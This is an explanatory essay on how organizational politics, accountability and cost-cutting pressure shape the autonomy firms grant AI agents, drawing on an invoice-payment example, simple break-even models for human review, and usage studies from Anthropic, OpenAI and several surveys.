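# How organizational politics shapes the autonomy firms give AI agents

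## Who decides what an AI agent may do without asking

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions such as running code, sending messages or changing records, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. Companies use agents in software development, customer service, IT support and bookkeeping, and each company must decide how much an agent may do without a person's approval.

What an AI agent may do without asking depends partly on how good the agent is. It also depends on who gets credit for the hours saved, who takes the blame for a payment to the wrong account, and whose department gets smaller. Organizational politics here means the pursuit of differing interests through decisions that no one person controls, and it does not require anyone to behave badly. A finance director who wants lower costs and an auditor who wants an explanation for every payment are both doing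 their jobs, and the agent's permissions result from bargaining between them and several other people.

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, which requires a system to do tasks independently for a user, with Anthropic's, which requires a language model to direct its own steps and use of tools. An agent's tools matter more than the wording of the definition for questions of permission, because an agent with no access to the payment system cannot pay anybody, however capable its model is.

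### What a firm grants

Granted autonomy is what a firm lets an agent do without a person's approval, which may be much less than the agent is able to do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. A very capable agent that must consult its user before each action has much less autonomy than a limited one that runs calculations in the background all day unsupervised.

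Most of an agent's authority is set through what looks like routine IT administration. Somebody decides which systems the agent can read or write to, how much it can spend, which actions need approval, and how long it may run before a person checks on it. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) describe delegated tasks that last anywhere from an instant to several weeks. They also call for tighter limits on authority where the result can't be undone, so that sending an email to an outsider needs more control than drafting one.

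*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines several of these settings into one rule. The agent hands a case to a person if its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds the agent's spending limit. Someone still has to choose the threshold, the list of irreversible actions and the limit.

How the firm enforces its choices also matters. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends access controls that make a forbidden tool impossible to call, rather than a written instruction not to call it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the more general distinction between what a system has permission to do and what it can actually cause. It adds that a reviewer needs information, time and a practical ability to refuse.

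That last requirement is close to oversight, which here means the firm's actual ability to notice, stop and reverse an agent's mistakes. One means of oversight is a human check, a step at which a person must review or approve the agent's work before it takes effect. Others include logs, audits and an off switch.

### An invoice agent at four levels

At the lowest level of autonomy, an agent that handles supplier invoices only prepares drafts. It reads the invoice, matches it to a known supplier, proposes accounting codes and leaves the draft for a clerk. Microsoft's Payables Agent works this way. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, it never posts an invoice or creates a new supplier record without a person's approval. It has its own user identity, so the records show which actions were the agent's, and an administrator can switch it off.

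At the second level, the agent compares the invoice with the order and the delivery, looks for duplicates and fraud, and recommends payment. A person still approves every payment but now starts from the agent's recommendation.

At the third level, the agent makes payments below a set amount by itself and sends larger ones to a person. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which offers designs for small and medium-sized companies, describes an invoice agent of roughly this type. It cannot release payments above a threshold on its own or change supplier records, and finance staff stay accountable for the payments. Sometimes users can choose between the second and third levels in the software. American Banker's *How AI agents are infiltrating business payments* described agents from the payments company Ramp that would either approve low-risk expenses or advise the human approver, depending on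 the user's settings.

An agent's limits can depend on the authority of the person it works for, which others in the firm can change. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a set of safety tests for workplace agents, includes a case in which an accounts-payable supervisor asks an assistant to register a payment of $86,400 and approve it if it falls within her limit. The authority table, the obvious file to check, lists her limit as $100,000, but a change notice that took effect four days earlier cut it to $50,000. The correct response is to register the payment, leave it unapproved and send it to the finance manager.

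At the fourth level, the agent makes every payment on its own and people inspect a sample afterwards. The technology doesn't force a firm to adopt this level. Forrester's *Top Agentic AI Use Cases For AP Automation In 2026* reports that some accounts-payable (AP) work, especially invoice data capture, already runs end to end with minimal human intervention, but that "agentic" branding is far more common than real autonomy.

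The biggest increase in risk is from the second level to the third, because a clerk can delete a bad draft, but money sent to a fraudster may never be recovered. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that should require approval.

A firm can also give an agent different levels of autonomy for different tasks. Dayos, an automation company whose case IMDA includes, scored its internal IT requests on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether human review at each step was realistic. The agent handled about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, subject to an audit every two weeks. Another 30% required an engineer's sign-off, and the agent did not handle the remaining 10%. Dayos builds the platform it was using, so it had a reason to present the arrangement favorably. Still, its third criterion openly makes the amount of supervision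 depend partly on how practical supervision is.

### What each party gains and answers for

Senior executives set the goals and the budget, and usually the list of permitted uses. They get credit for lower costs and for a company that appears to keep up. They will not hear about a single wrong invoice, but a scandal can end their careers.

The question of what an agent may do without asking will reach the manager of accounts payable. She has to process invoices on time with the staff she has, so an agent that clears the backlog helps her. But she is responsible for errors, and if the agent does well enough, she may lose staff, and with them some of her standing in the firm. The engineers who connect the agent want it to work and want people to use it. They hear complaints when it breaks and when it stops too often to ask permission.

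Risk functions, such as compliance, security and internal audit, are departments meant to limit the firm's losses. They rarely get credit when a payment goes out a day sooner, but they are blamed for fraud they let through. Legal is also a risk function. Its staff consider contracts and what a court or regulator might later read, so a record of human approval is useful to them even if the approver barely looked.

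Vendors and insurers also influence how much autonomy a firm gives its agents. A vendor generally earns more when customers hand over more work, though a public disaster involving its product would hurt its business. Ramp said in 2026 that a new capability of its invoice agent would activate automatically for customers on one of its plans, as a step toward what it called "zero-touch AP" (accounts payable). When a feature is on by default, the customer's first decision about autonomy is whether to turn it off. An insurer has to pay claims, so it has reason to ask for controls, charge firms more if they lack them, or exclude the risk from coverage.

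These are tendencies, and people do act against them. They also rarely act alone. The accounting firm PwC's Singapore practice, another of IMDA's cases, splits accountability for a report-drafting agent among four parties, each with some say in what the agent may do. A business owner must make sure human oversight exists, a risk team advises on access, developers configure the tools, and users review the output.

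### Formal and real authority

A firm may know who signs off on a decision without knowing who actually makes it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a superior and a subordinate, both human, try to find out which of several projects is worth doing.

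The superior learns the truth with probability *E*, and a higher *E* costs her more effort. The subordinate learns it with probability *e*. If she is informed she picks her favourite project, worth *B* to her. If only he is informed he proposes his own favourite, and she approves it, since without information she would probably choose something worse. His proposal is worth α*B* to her on average, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how well their interests agree. If neither knows anything, nothing happens. Her expected gain, before the cost of her own effort, is therefore

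*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α × *B*.

The second term covers the cases where he has real authority. Suppose she looks properly into 10% of cases and he is informed in 90%. Although she formally decides every case, she makes the choice in only 10%, and his proposal goes through unexamined in 81% (90% of the remaining 90%).

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior investigates a decision until the marginal cost of her effort equals (1 − α*e*) × *B*, where α is the chance that her interests and the subordinate's coincide, *e* is the chance that the subordinate is informed, and *B* is her gain from her preferred project. She therefore investigates less as the subordinate becomes better informed. With α at 0.9, raising *e* from 0.5 to 0.95 cuts her incentive to investigate by about three quarters. If the subordinate is an AI agent, improving the agent gives a sensible reviewer less reason to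 review, and real authority shifts to the agent without anyone changing the policy. Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency, both common in accounts payable at month's end, have the same effect.

They also consider an arrangement in which the subordinate acts first and the superior can reverse him later, but at a high cost. She then steps in only when the loss is bigger than the cost of reversal. The invoice agent's fourth level, with its audits after the fact, is similar.

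Aghion and Tirole's theory of delegation applies only partly to AI agents. They see initiative as the main benefit of delegating, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled stops doing the research. An invoice agent reads the same invoices however often people overrule it. A firm that delegates to an agent therefore still gives up control, but without much of the benefit that would make up for it. The argument may still hold for the employees who configure and run the agent.

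Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the distinction between formal and real authority to commercial AI. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. Park also places the vendor above the manager, because the vendor's training choices limit what the system will recommend. Customers cannot change those choices, but their managers remain responsible for the resulting decisions.

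Ramp reported that its agents had issued 90,000 approval recommendations and that customers accepted 90% of them. It is hard to tell from outside whether the reviewers or the agents were really making these decisions. The agents could be good and the reviewers careful, or the reviewers could be approving recommendations without checking them. To find out, one would need to know how many of the bad recommendations the reviewers accepted.

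### When a human check is worth its cost

Suppose a check costs *c* per case. The agent makes an error with probability *p*, the check catches a share *d* of the errors, and an error that gets through costs *L*. Without the check the firm loses *p* × *L* per case on average. With it, the firm loses *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* and also pays *c*. Subtract one from the other and the break-even rule follows: keep the check if

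*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a clerk's review of an invoice costs $4, the agent makes errors on 1% of invoices, the clerk catches 60% of those errors, and each uncaught error costs $1,000. The review prevents an average loss of 0.01 × 0.6 × $1,000 = $6 per invoice, so the firm should keep it. The review would cost more than it saves if the agent's error rate fell below about 0.67%, or one invoice in 150. It would also do so if the clerk got bored and caught fewer than 40% of the errors, though in that case it may be better to fix the review than to drop it.

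Now give the decision to a person instead of to "the firm". She gets credit for a share *s* of the saving and answers for a share *b* of the loss. She gains by dropping the check when

*s* × *c* > *b* × *p* × *d* × *L*.

If *s* and *b* are equal, her interest matches the firm's. But if the whole saving shows up in her budget and half of any loss is charged to someone else's, she compares a $4 saving with a $3 expected loss and drops a check that was earning the firm $2 per invoice. A risk officer might get a tenth of the credit and all of the blame. He compares $0.40 with $6, and will keep defending the check until the agent errs on fewer than one invoice in 1,500, long after the check has begun to cost the firm more than it saves.

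The same arithmetic gives a spending limit. If a bad payment loses the full invoice amount and errors are equally likely at every size, the firm should let the agent pay invoices of up to *c* ÷ (*p* × *d*), or about $667, without asking. Although they agree with the firm on every fact about the agent, the manager with half the blame would prefer a limit of about $1,333, and the risk officer about $67.

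In practice, they won't agree on every fact, because *p* and *d* are hard to know. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) examined the full log of a large company's purchasing and payment process and found that past records could seem to cover the process well while leaving gaps in the evidence about what should happen next. An average error rate hides those gaps. The rate also changes with the rules, since a fraudster who learns of a $667 limit will send invoices for $650. When the numbers are this uncertain, each party can in good faith pick the estimate that suits it.

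### When delegation outpaces oversight

Delegation outpaces oversight when an agent's authority grows faster than the firm's ability to notice and reverse its errors. Greater autonomy alone is not evidence of this. For example, a firm makes a sound decision if it stops having a clerk review the agent's work because the agent's error rate has fallen to one in 1,000.

Losses can rise even as the agent improves. At 10,000 invoices a month and the numbers above, the agent makes 100 errors, the clerks catch 60, and the other 40 cost $40,000. The firm then doubles the volume but keeps the same clerks, who start to skim and catch only 30% of errors. The agent's error rate halves, so it still makes 100 errors a month, but the clerks now miss 70, which cost $70,000.

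IMDA warns that agents can act too fast for anyone to catch an unauthorised action before it does harm, and that requiring people to approve actions continuously leads to alert fatigue and too much trust in the system. Suppose the invoice agent, now paying alone, sends 500 payments each working day, and the accountants check payments against bank statements once a month. A systematic mistake, such as a wrong rule for reading bank details, could affect 10,000 payments before anyone sees it, compared with 500 if the accountants checked daily.

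## The case that autonomy follows capability and experience

A new clerk in accounts payable typically starts with a low spending limit and a supervisor who checks everything. If six months pass without a serious mistake, the supervisor raises the limit and checks less often. Perhaps firms treat AI agents the same way, extending their authority as they prove reliable. Politics could then delay a decision by a few months, or lead two similar departments to choose differently for a while, but firms would eventually give agents roughly the autonomy they can handle well.

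The break-even rule gives this argument from earned trust a good deal of support. The spending limits that the manager and the risk officer wanted for the invoice agent, about $1,333 and $67, both rise as its error rate falls, doubling if it makes half as many errors. If it makes a hundredth as many, even the risk officer would let it pay up to $6,667 without asking. The two would still want different limits, but once both limits exceed the usual invoice, the difference affects few payments.

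The rule also gives a rough idea of how much experience a firm needs. At an error rate of 0.67%, the break-even point for the clerk's review, a reviewer who catches every mistake would have only a 5% chance of seeing none in 450 invoices. A clerk who catches 60% of mistakes would need to check about 750 invoices without finding one to be equally confident that the error rate is lower. A firm with 10,000 invoices a month processes that many in two working days, while a firm with 100 a month needs seven or eight months. Two firms could therefore grant the same agent very different autonomy for most of a year, even if politics played no part, because one has seen much more of its work.

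People do seem to learn in roughly this way. According to *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), users raise their estimate of an AI's accuracy when they see it succeed and lower it when they see it fail, though their estimates often lag behind its true performance. MIT Sloan similarly advises managers to expect to spend more time auditing a new agent than the work itself would have taken, and to keep going until they reach "trust-based autonomy".

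The comparison with a new employee has weak points. A vendor can replace the model behind an agent overnight, and the clean run of 750 invoices then belongs to a model the firm no longer uses. Users also can't learn from results they never look at. *Soei* (2026), which studied 45 real sessions with coding agents, found that about a quarter of the interactions that changed code ended with the change unverified. Nobody has yet shown that users' trust comes to match an agent's actual reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes fully delegating tasks that agents do consistently and safely, but calls for long-term studies of this question.

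### What Anthropic measured

The most detailed evidence for the earned-trust view comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic used data from two sources. In Claude Code, its agent for software work, it could follow whole sessions. It also sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending an email, and Anthropic could see these API calls only in isolation.

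At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user turned on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. The share rose gradually to over 40% by 750 sessions.

More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and stop it when it goes wrong. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

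The 99.9th percentile of turn length also rose, from just under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes by early January, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. Among Anthropic's employees, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Of the study's findings, this looks most like a firm giving more latitude to an agent that has improved, although Anthropic also makes the agent.

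The longest turns grew smoothly while new models were coming out. If autonomy depended only on what models can do, turn length should have jumped with each release. Anthropic suggests that heavy users were building trust, trying more ambitious work and benefiting from steady improvements to the product. The smooth rise is consistent with earned trust, which predicts a lag because users need time to find out what a new model can do.

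After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, which is hard to explain if users simply trust the agent more over time. Anthropic suggests two possible reasons. One is that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, bringing in many beginners. The other is that people may have moved from hobby projects to more tightly defined work tasks after the holidays. If so, some users gave the agent less autonomy when they had to answer to an employer.

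### Deployment overhang

Anthropic concluded that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, and called the gap a "deployment overhang". It cited METR, an organization that tests AI capabilities, which estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, by comparison, only one turn in 1,000 lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

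Anthropic acknowledges that the two numbers measure different things. METR's is the time a person would need, while the Claude Code figure is how long the agent ran. A fast agent might do five hours of human work in 42 minutes. METR's number is also based on a 50% success rate. A finance director wouldn't let an agent pay suppliers without approval if half the payments were wrong, so a careful firm will always grant less autonomy than that number suggests. An overhang measured this way would exist even if nobody in the firm were holding the agent back.

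Some of the gap may exist because firms don't know what to use AI for. *Mapping AI into Production*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups. Researchers told some of them how other firms had reorganized their production around AI, and those startups found 44% more uses for it without needing a better model.

Anthropic's data are limited as evidence about firms. They come from one vendor and mostly from software work, where running the code is an easy way to check whether the agent was right. Software engineering made up nearly half of all tool calls on the API. Claude also classified the data and tended to report human involvement where there was none, so the 73% of tool calls that appeared to have a person in the loop is best read as an upper limit.

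The study's biggest limit is that it follows users, so it can't distinguish a freelancer who turns on auto-approval by choice from a bank employee whose security department has forbidden it. The comparison by experience covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start, in which case part of the rise from 20% to 40% reflects which users stayed.

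One result from the API doesn't fit earned trust very well. People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. If people gave agents freedom in proportion to their reliability, we would expect them to supervise harder work more closely. Anthropic offers two explanations: complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, and approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. Under the break-even rule, the second explanation means that autonomy rises because checking takes more effort, whether or not the agent has earned more trust.

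Anthropic may be an example. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their work week to read everything their agents produced. With that much output, people will read a smaller share of it regardless of how much they trust it.

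### Later data from Anthropic and OpenAI

A follow-up, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), looked at about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Each instruction from an expert set off about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice. The difference remained after Anthropic controlled for the type of work, its value, the user's occupation and the model family.

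"Expert" here means someone who knows the task, so an accountant who has never programmed counts as one if they know exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce. The experience that lets an agent do more can therefore be the user's experience of the work, and a firm might get more out of an agent by giving it to a good bookkeeper than by waiting for people to trust it more.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14, new sessions on its individual and team plans would no longer ask for approval of each action. Instead, an automated check would review the actions and block risky ones. Large corporate customers kept the old default at first, though their administrators could switch earlier. In June, 25% of interactive sessions had already started with permission checks bypassed, presumably by choice. Since August, a session without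 step-by-step approval may mean only that the user left the settings alone, like a Ramp customer who never turned off the automatic invoice feature. A repeat of the February study would therefore have trouble distinguishing users who trust the agent from those who never changed the default.

OpenAI's data on its own agent, Codex, are newer and show faster change. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used a model to estimate how long an experienced person would need for the tasks that individual users gave to Codex. The share of users who made at least one request estimated at eight hours or more of human work rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. OpenAI's companion article, *How agents are transforming work* (2026), reports that adoption grew "in tandem" with Codex's capabilities, as the capability view would predict. People are unlikely to ask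 an agent for a day's work if they expect it to fail, though asking for the work is not quite the same as leaving the agent alone to do it.

Johnston and colleagues nevertheless argue that capability can't be the whole explanation, because people with access to the same models use them so differently. They compared how many tokens (the small units of text that models produce) users generated with Codex and with ChatGPT, and looked at whether users ran several agents at once.

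| | Individual users | Users in other organizations | OpenAI employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once in the week studied | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

OpenAI's employees have no usage limits, know the models well and do work that suits the models, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of management. The company's non-technical departments provide more suggestive evidence. In January 2026, legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex. By early April it accounted for about 20% of their output tokens, and within another month about 75%. Johnston and colleagues note that the period coincided with an internal drive to adopt Codex, including training sessions. Training can speed up learning, so the increase is compatible with the earned-trust view, but a few weeks isn't long for a lawyer to build up a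 record of an agent's reliability.

OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* compares usage across firms. In June 2026, firms in the top 10% by usage generated 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as firms in the middle, up from 2.6 times in January, although all of them had access to the same models. OpenAI ranks firms each month by this same measure, which guarantees some gap but does not explain why it tripled. If all firms were learning the same facts about the same agents, one might expect the slower ones to start catching up. They may still do so, since six months is a short time. Tokens also measure how much work agents do rather than what they may do without asking, so a firm could have a high count even if a person approved every step.

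### An experiment with startup founders

Usage data can't separate what people believe about an agent from what they are willing to let it do. Innessa Colaiacovo and Rembrand Koning tried to separate the two in *Delegating to AI*, a Harvard Business School working paper from June 2026. They surveyed 199 founders of technology startups in North America. The firms had 16 employees on average, and 66% sold something that included generative AI. If opinions about an AI's capability decide how much any group delegates to it, they should do so for these founders.

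Colaiacovo and Koning asked the founders how often AI could handle customer-service inquiries as well as a skilled person, and then how likely they would be to give the work to a person alone, a person working with AI, or AI alone. The likelihoods averaged 42.2% for a person alone, 74.2% for a person with AI and 39.3% for AI alone. They add up to more than 100% because the founders rated each option separately.

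In the experimental part, founders saw randomly assigned information, either optimistic or pessimistic, about how well AI performs in customer service. Those who saw the optimistic version rated AI's performance about 5 percentage points higher than the others did, and were about 4 points more willing to delegate to AI alone. Because assignment was random, the information must have caused the difference, give or take sampling error. If the information affected willingness only by changing beliefs about performance, each extra point of believed performance added about 0.8 points of willingness. This substantial effect supports the core of the earned-trust view.

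But even founders who thought AI could match a person on about half of inquiries varied widely in their willingness to let it work alone. After the founders saw the new information, their revised beliefs explained only a minority of the variation in their revised preferences. Good news about AI might move one founder's preference from 10% to 14% and another's from 80% to 84%, so that both respond to the evidence but remain as far apart as before.

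The founders' estimates for their own firms varied just as much. On average they thought they would need 55% more employees to produce the same output without generative AI, but the median answer was 17%, and about 30% said they would need nobody extra. The average was 91.4% among founders who had formally built AI into their workflows and 24% among those whose employees used it informally. These are guesses about a situation the founders have never been in, and the firms that integrated AI probably differed in other ways too.

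### What the remaining disagreement could reflect

The rest is hard to attribute to politics in this sample, because the founder of a 16-person company has no audit department to persuade and few middle managers, if any. She keeps most of the savings from an agent and bears most of the losses. She may have investors to please, since over half of these firms had raised venture capital, but she is about as close as a real person gets to the single decision-maker the break-even rule assumes. If founders in her position disagree this much, large differences between firms can arise with very little internal politics, and a bank that grants its agents less autonomy than a rival does may just have a more cautious person in charge.

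Some of the disagreement is probably sensible. How often a founder expects the agent to be wrong is separate from how much a mistake would cost her. When the agent gives a bad answer, a founder who sells a $5 phone app loses one such sale, while a founder with a dozen clients who run their payroll on her software could lose a twelfth of her revenue. Customers may also expect to talk to a person, even where AI would answer just as well.

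Studies of users find this sensitivity to consequences. The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) usually gave agents tasks of a minute or less when working on software customers already used, but one let an agent run for 20 to 25 minutes on a prototype. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally and An (2026) had 20 students try a general-purpose agent on five everyday tasks. The students most wanted to approve the agent's actions when it handled email, a task of only moderate stakes, because a sent message can't be taken back and other people see it. They worried less about a higher-stakes task whose result they could verify. These findings are consistent with the earned-trust view if "reliable" means reliable enough for the particular task.

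Individual taste is harder to explain by capability and experience. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September about how much autonomy they gave coding agents in 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1%. Since the respondents had many different employers, some of the apparent personal preference may be company policy. The other 70.3% could be anything from developers varying their approach by task to measurement error, and some of the founders' disagreement may also be survey noise.

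People also disagreed about what to delegate to AI before today's agents existed. *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do* (2019) surveyed people on which tasks to delegate and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.063 for personal judgments and 0.174 for expert ones.

When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to grant more autonomy, more than half of the answers included a request for agents with firm limits, visible behavior or reversible actions. Many of those developers also wanted reliability. But a firm can add limits and an undo button itself, without waiting for a better model, and so change how much harm a mistake does and how likely it is to be caught.

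Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 448 developers at Microsoft for *You Shall Not Pass!*, which removes differences between employers. Developers with more AI experience accepted more autonomy, as the earned-trust view predicts, and so did those with a higher tolerance for risk. Developers were more willing to let AI make decisions when a task was mentally demanding, and less willing when they identified with the work. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), drawing on earlier research, notes that people can think an agent is perfectly accurate and still want to keep a task because they find it meaningful or value being its author.

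Choudhuri and colleagues also found that developers were less likely to let AI act for them on tasks for which they felt accountable. They measured task importance separately, so this is probably more than a tendency to guard important work. Politics could matter most here, because firms decide who is accountable for what. A manager who is no longer accountable for bad payments might raise the invoice agent's limit the next day, even if its error rate hasn't changed. The Microsoft survey shows only an association, though. A better test would repeat the founders' experiment in a larger firm, giving every manager the same information about the agent's performance and varying who is accountable for its mistakes.

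## The case that pressure to cut staff and show AI use raises autonomy

A manager deciding whether to keep a human check weighs the blame for a mistake against the credit for a saving, and the credit may matter as much as the blame. A firm that rewards people for cutting staff or using AI gives them a reason to let agents act alone, regardless of the agents' record. Autonomy may therefore rise while the agents' error rate stays the same, which the earned-trust view does not predict.

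### From a promised saving to a higher payment limit

Suppose the finance director of the company with the invoice agent tells the board that AI will halve the cost of reviewing invoices. The company handles 10,000 invoices a month at $4 a review, so he has promised to save $20,000 a month, and he cuts that amount from the accounts-payable budget immediately. The manager still has 10,000 invoices a month but can now pay for only 5,000 reviews, though nobody has decided that half the invoices should go unreviewed.

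She could ask for the money back, but she would have to tell the director that his promise was wrong. She could let invoices pile up until suppliers complain, or tell the clerks to spend half as long on each one. Or she could raise the agent's payment limit until half the invoices fall below it. Raising the limit draws the least attention, and it gives the agent authority over 5,000 more payments a month for reasons unrelated to its reliability.

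Pressure to cut staff can easily remove a human check because the check's cost sits in one department's budget, while most of the losses it prevents never show up in any budget. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the trade-off in terms of what economists call agency costs, the costs of having someone else act on your behalf. Letting an agent do more lowers the cost of monitoring it but raises the "residual loss", the damage from decisions the firm would not have made itself. In accounts payable, monitoring appears as clerks' wages, while the residual loss is scattered among duplicate payments, fraud write-offs and hours on the phone with suppliers, so no one is clearly responsible for it.

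Under the break-even rule, a manager who gets full credit for the saving (*s* = 1) and half the blame for losses (*b* = 0.5) drops the $4 check, because only $3 of the $6 it prevents counts against her. If she drops it for all 10,000 invoices, she gains $10,000 a month by her own reckoning, while the firm is $20,000 a month worse off. She would make the same choice at any error rate below about 1.33%, which is twice the firm's break-even point.

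Cutting the budget in advance creates a separate problem. Suppose that going $4 over budget hurts the manager twice as much as saving $4 would have helped her. Keeping the check then costs her the equivalent of $8 per invoice, so she would drop it even if she answered for the whole $6 loss. A firm that charges every mistake to the manager responsible can therefore still lose a worthwhile check if it has already cut her budget.

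### Why the saving arrives before the loss

When a firm stops having staff check an agent's work, it knows in advance how much it will save, and the saving shows up in the first month's accounts, usually credited to a particular person. Losses from errors the staff would have caught may take much longer to appear.

Suppose the clerks' reviews mainly prevent large frauds, and that one invoice in 100,000 would lead to a $600,000 loss without them. The average loss prevented is still $6 per invoice, so the firm should keep the reviews. But at 10,000 invoices a month, such a fraud would occur only about once every ten months. A manager who drops the reviews has a 74% chance of getting through the first quarter without one, having saved $120,000. She has a 30% chance of getting through the year without one, and by then she may have moved to a better job and left the risk to her successor.

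When the fraud does happen, others share the consequences with the manager. The insurer may pay part of the loss, the treasury department may have to explain why the bank released the money, and the IT department may be blamed for the agent's settings. In the example, the manager takes half the blame, which could easily be an overestimate.

A quarter without a disaster also looks like evidence that the agent is reliable. The manager can point to 30,000 payments made without one and ask for a higher limit, and an outside observer would see trust growing with experience. When the losses at stake are rare, pressure to save money and earned trust can therefore produce the same record.

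### Hiring rules and hires that never happened

In spring 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff in a memo that teams had to show why they couldn't get the work done with AI before asking for more headcount or resources (Tom's Guide, *Shopify CEO says employees must prove AI can't do the job*). The memo also told them to imagine their area with autonomous AI agents already on the team.

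The consultancy Forrester objected, in *What You Can Learn From Shopify's CEO's Memo On Workforce AI*, that teams can't prove a negative. A manager can show that today's agent fails at a task, but not that every possible arrangement of agents would fail. This is a particular problem for human checks, because if she asks for a clerk to review an agent's payments, somebody can always suggest using a second agent instead. Still, Lütke's rule covers staff and resources, not which actions an agent may take without approval. It is good evidence that a company set its budget before automation was proven, but only indirect evidence about autonomy.

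ServiceNow, which sells business software and AI agents, is a more recent case. Kobie (2026), in *AI let ServiceNow reduce headcount*, reported on December 3 that the company had used agents to avoid hiring 6,000 people this year and hoped to save $1 billion. Those hires would have been in addition to the 3,500 people who joined through acquisitions. Its chief executive, Bill McDermott, said that nobody had been laid off because of AI.

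McDermott's number depends on how many people the company would have hired without agents, and he didn't explain the estimate. Kobie notes that ServiceNow grew by fewer than 3,000 people between 2024 and 2025 and has never grown by close to McDermott's number in a year. ServiceNow also has a product to sell. If headcount stayed flat while acquisitions added 3,500 people, then about 3,500 more people must have left than joined in other ways, which McDermott's total doesn't show.

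When a company avoids making a hire, it can remove a check on its agents without anybody noticing, because no reviewer loses a job and no one has to defend the decision to stop reviewing. But McDermott's figures don't show whether ServiceNow's agents now act without approval or whether its existing employees approve more of their work. He also argued that companies need a kill switch for agents, so even an executive enthusiastic about the savings may want some oversight.

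Other companies have made or announced outright cuts. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) cites a CNBC report from September 2025 in which Salesforce's chief executive confirmed 4,000 layoffs and said he needed "less heads" with AI. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, according to *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026). Managers of that workforce now have four years to find automation that meets the target.

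### Whether firms cut before the automation works

If a firm cuts staff only after an agent has shown that it can do their work, the cut results from trust the agent has earned. The savings argument holds only if at least some firms cut staff before the agent has shown this.

Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues studied hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs at US public companies over five years. Ma (2026) reports in *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* that the two kinds of announcement rose together, and that some companies started laying people off before they invested, to free up money for AI. He attributes this to pressure on managers to show a quick return. Executives were consistently optimistic about AI on about 10,000 earnings calls, but their optimism had no significant relationship with productivity.

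A Gartner survey of 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue also suggests that firms cut staff without waiting for proof that AI pays off. Angelo (2026), in *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think*, reports that 80% of the companies that had piloted AI or autonomous technology had reduced their workforce, and that the rate was nearly the same whether or not the technology had paid off. If firms waited for proof, those with good results should have cut more often. Some of the firms with poor results may have cut staff for unrelated reasons, though. Gartner's Helen Poitevin also described the layoffs as small and mostly a one-time exercise, which doesn't sound like firms handing whole departments over to agents.

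Firms also seem to plan cuts before they know how people and agents will work together. In a survey by the consulting firm Mercer, reported by Tom's Hardware, 99% of chief executives expected AI and automation to bring at least some headcount reduction within two years. Only 32% of executives thought their organizations were good at combining human labor with AI. McEachran (2026), in *Why IT leaders need to be involved in layoff decision-making*, argues that firms often don't consult the staff closest to the technology about layoffs, though these staff are better placed to judge what it can automate.

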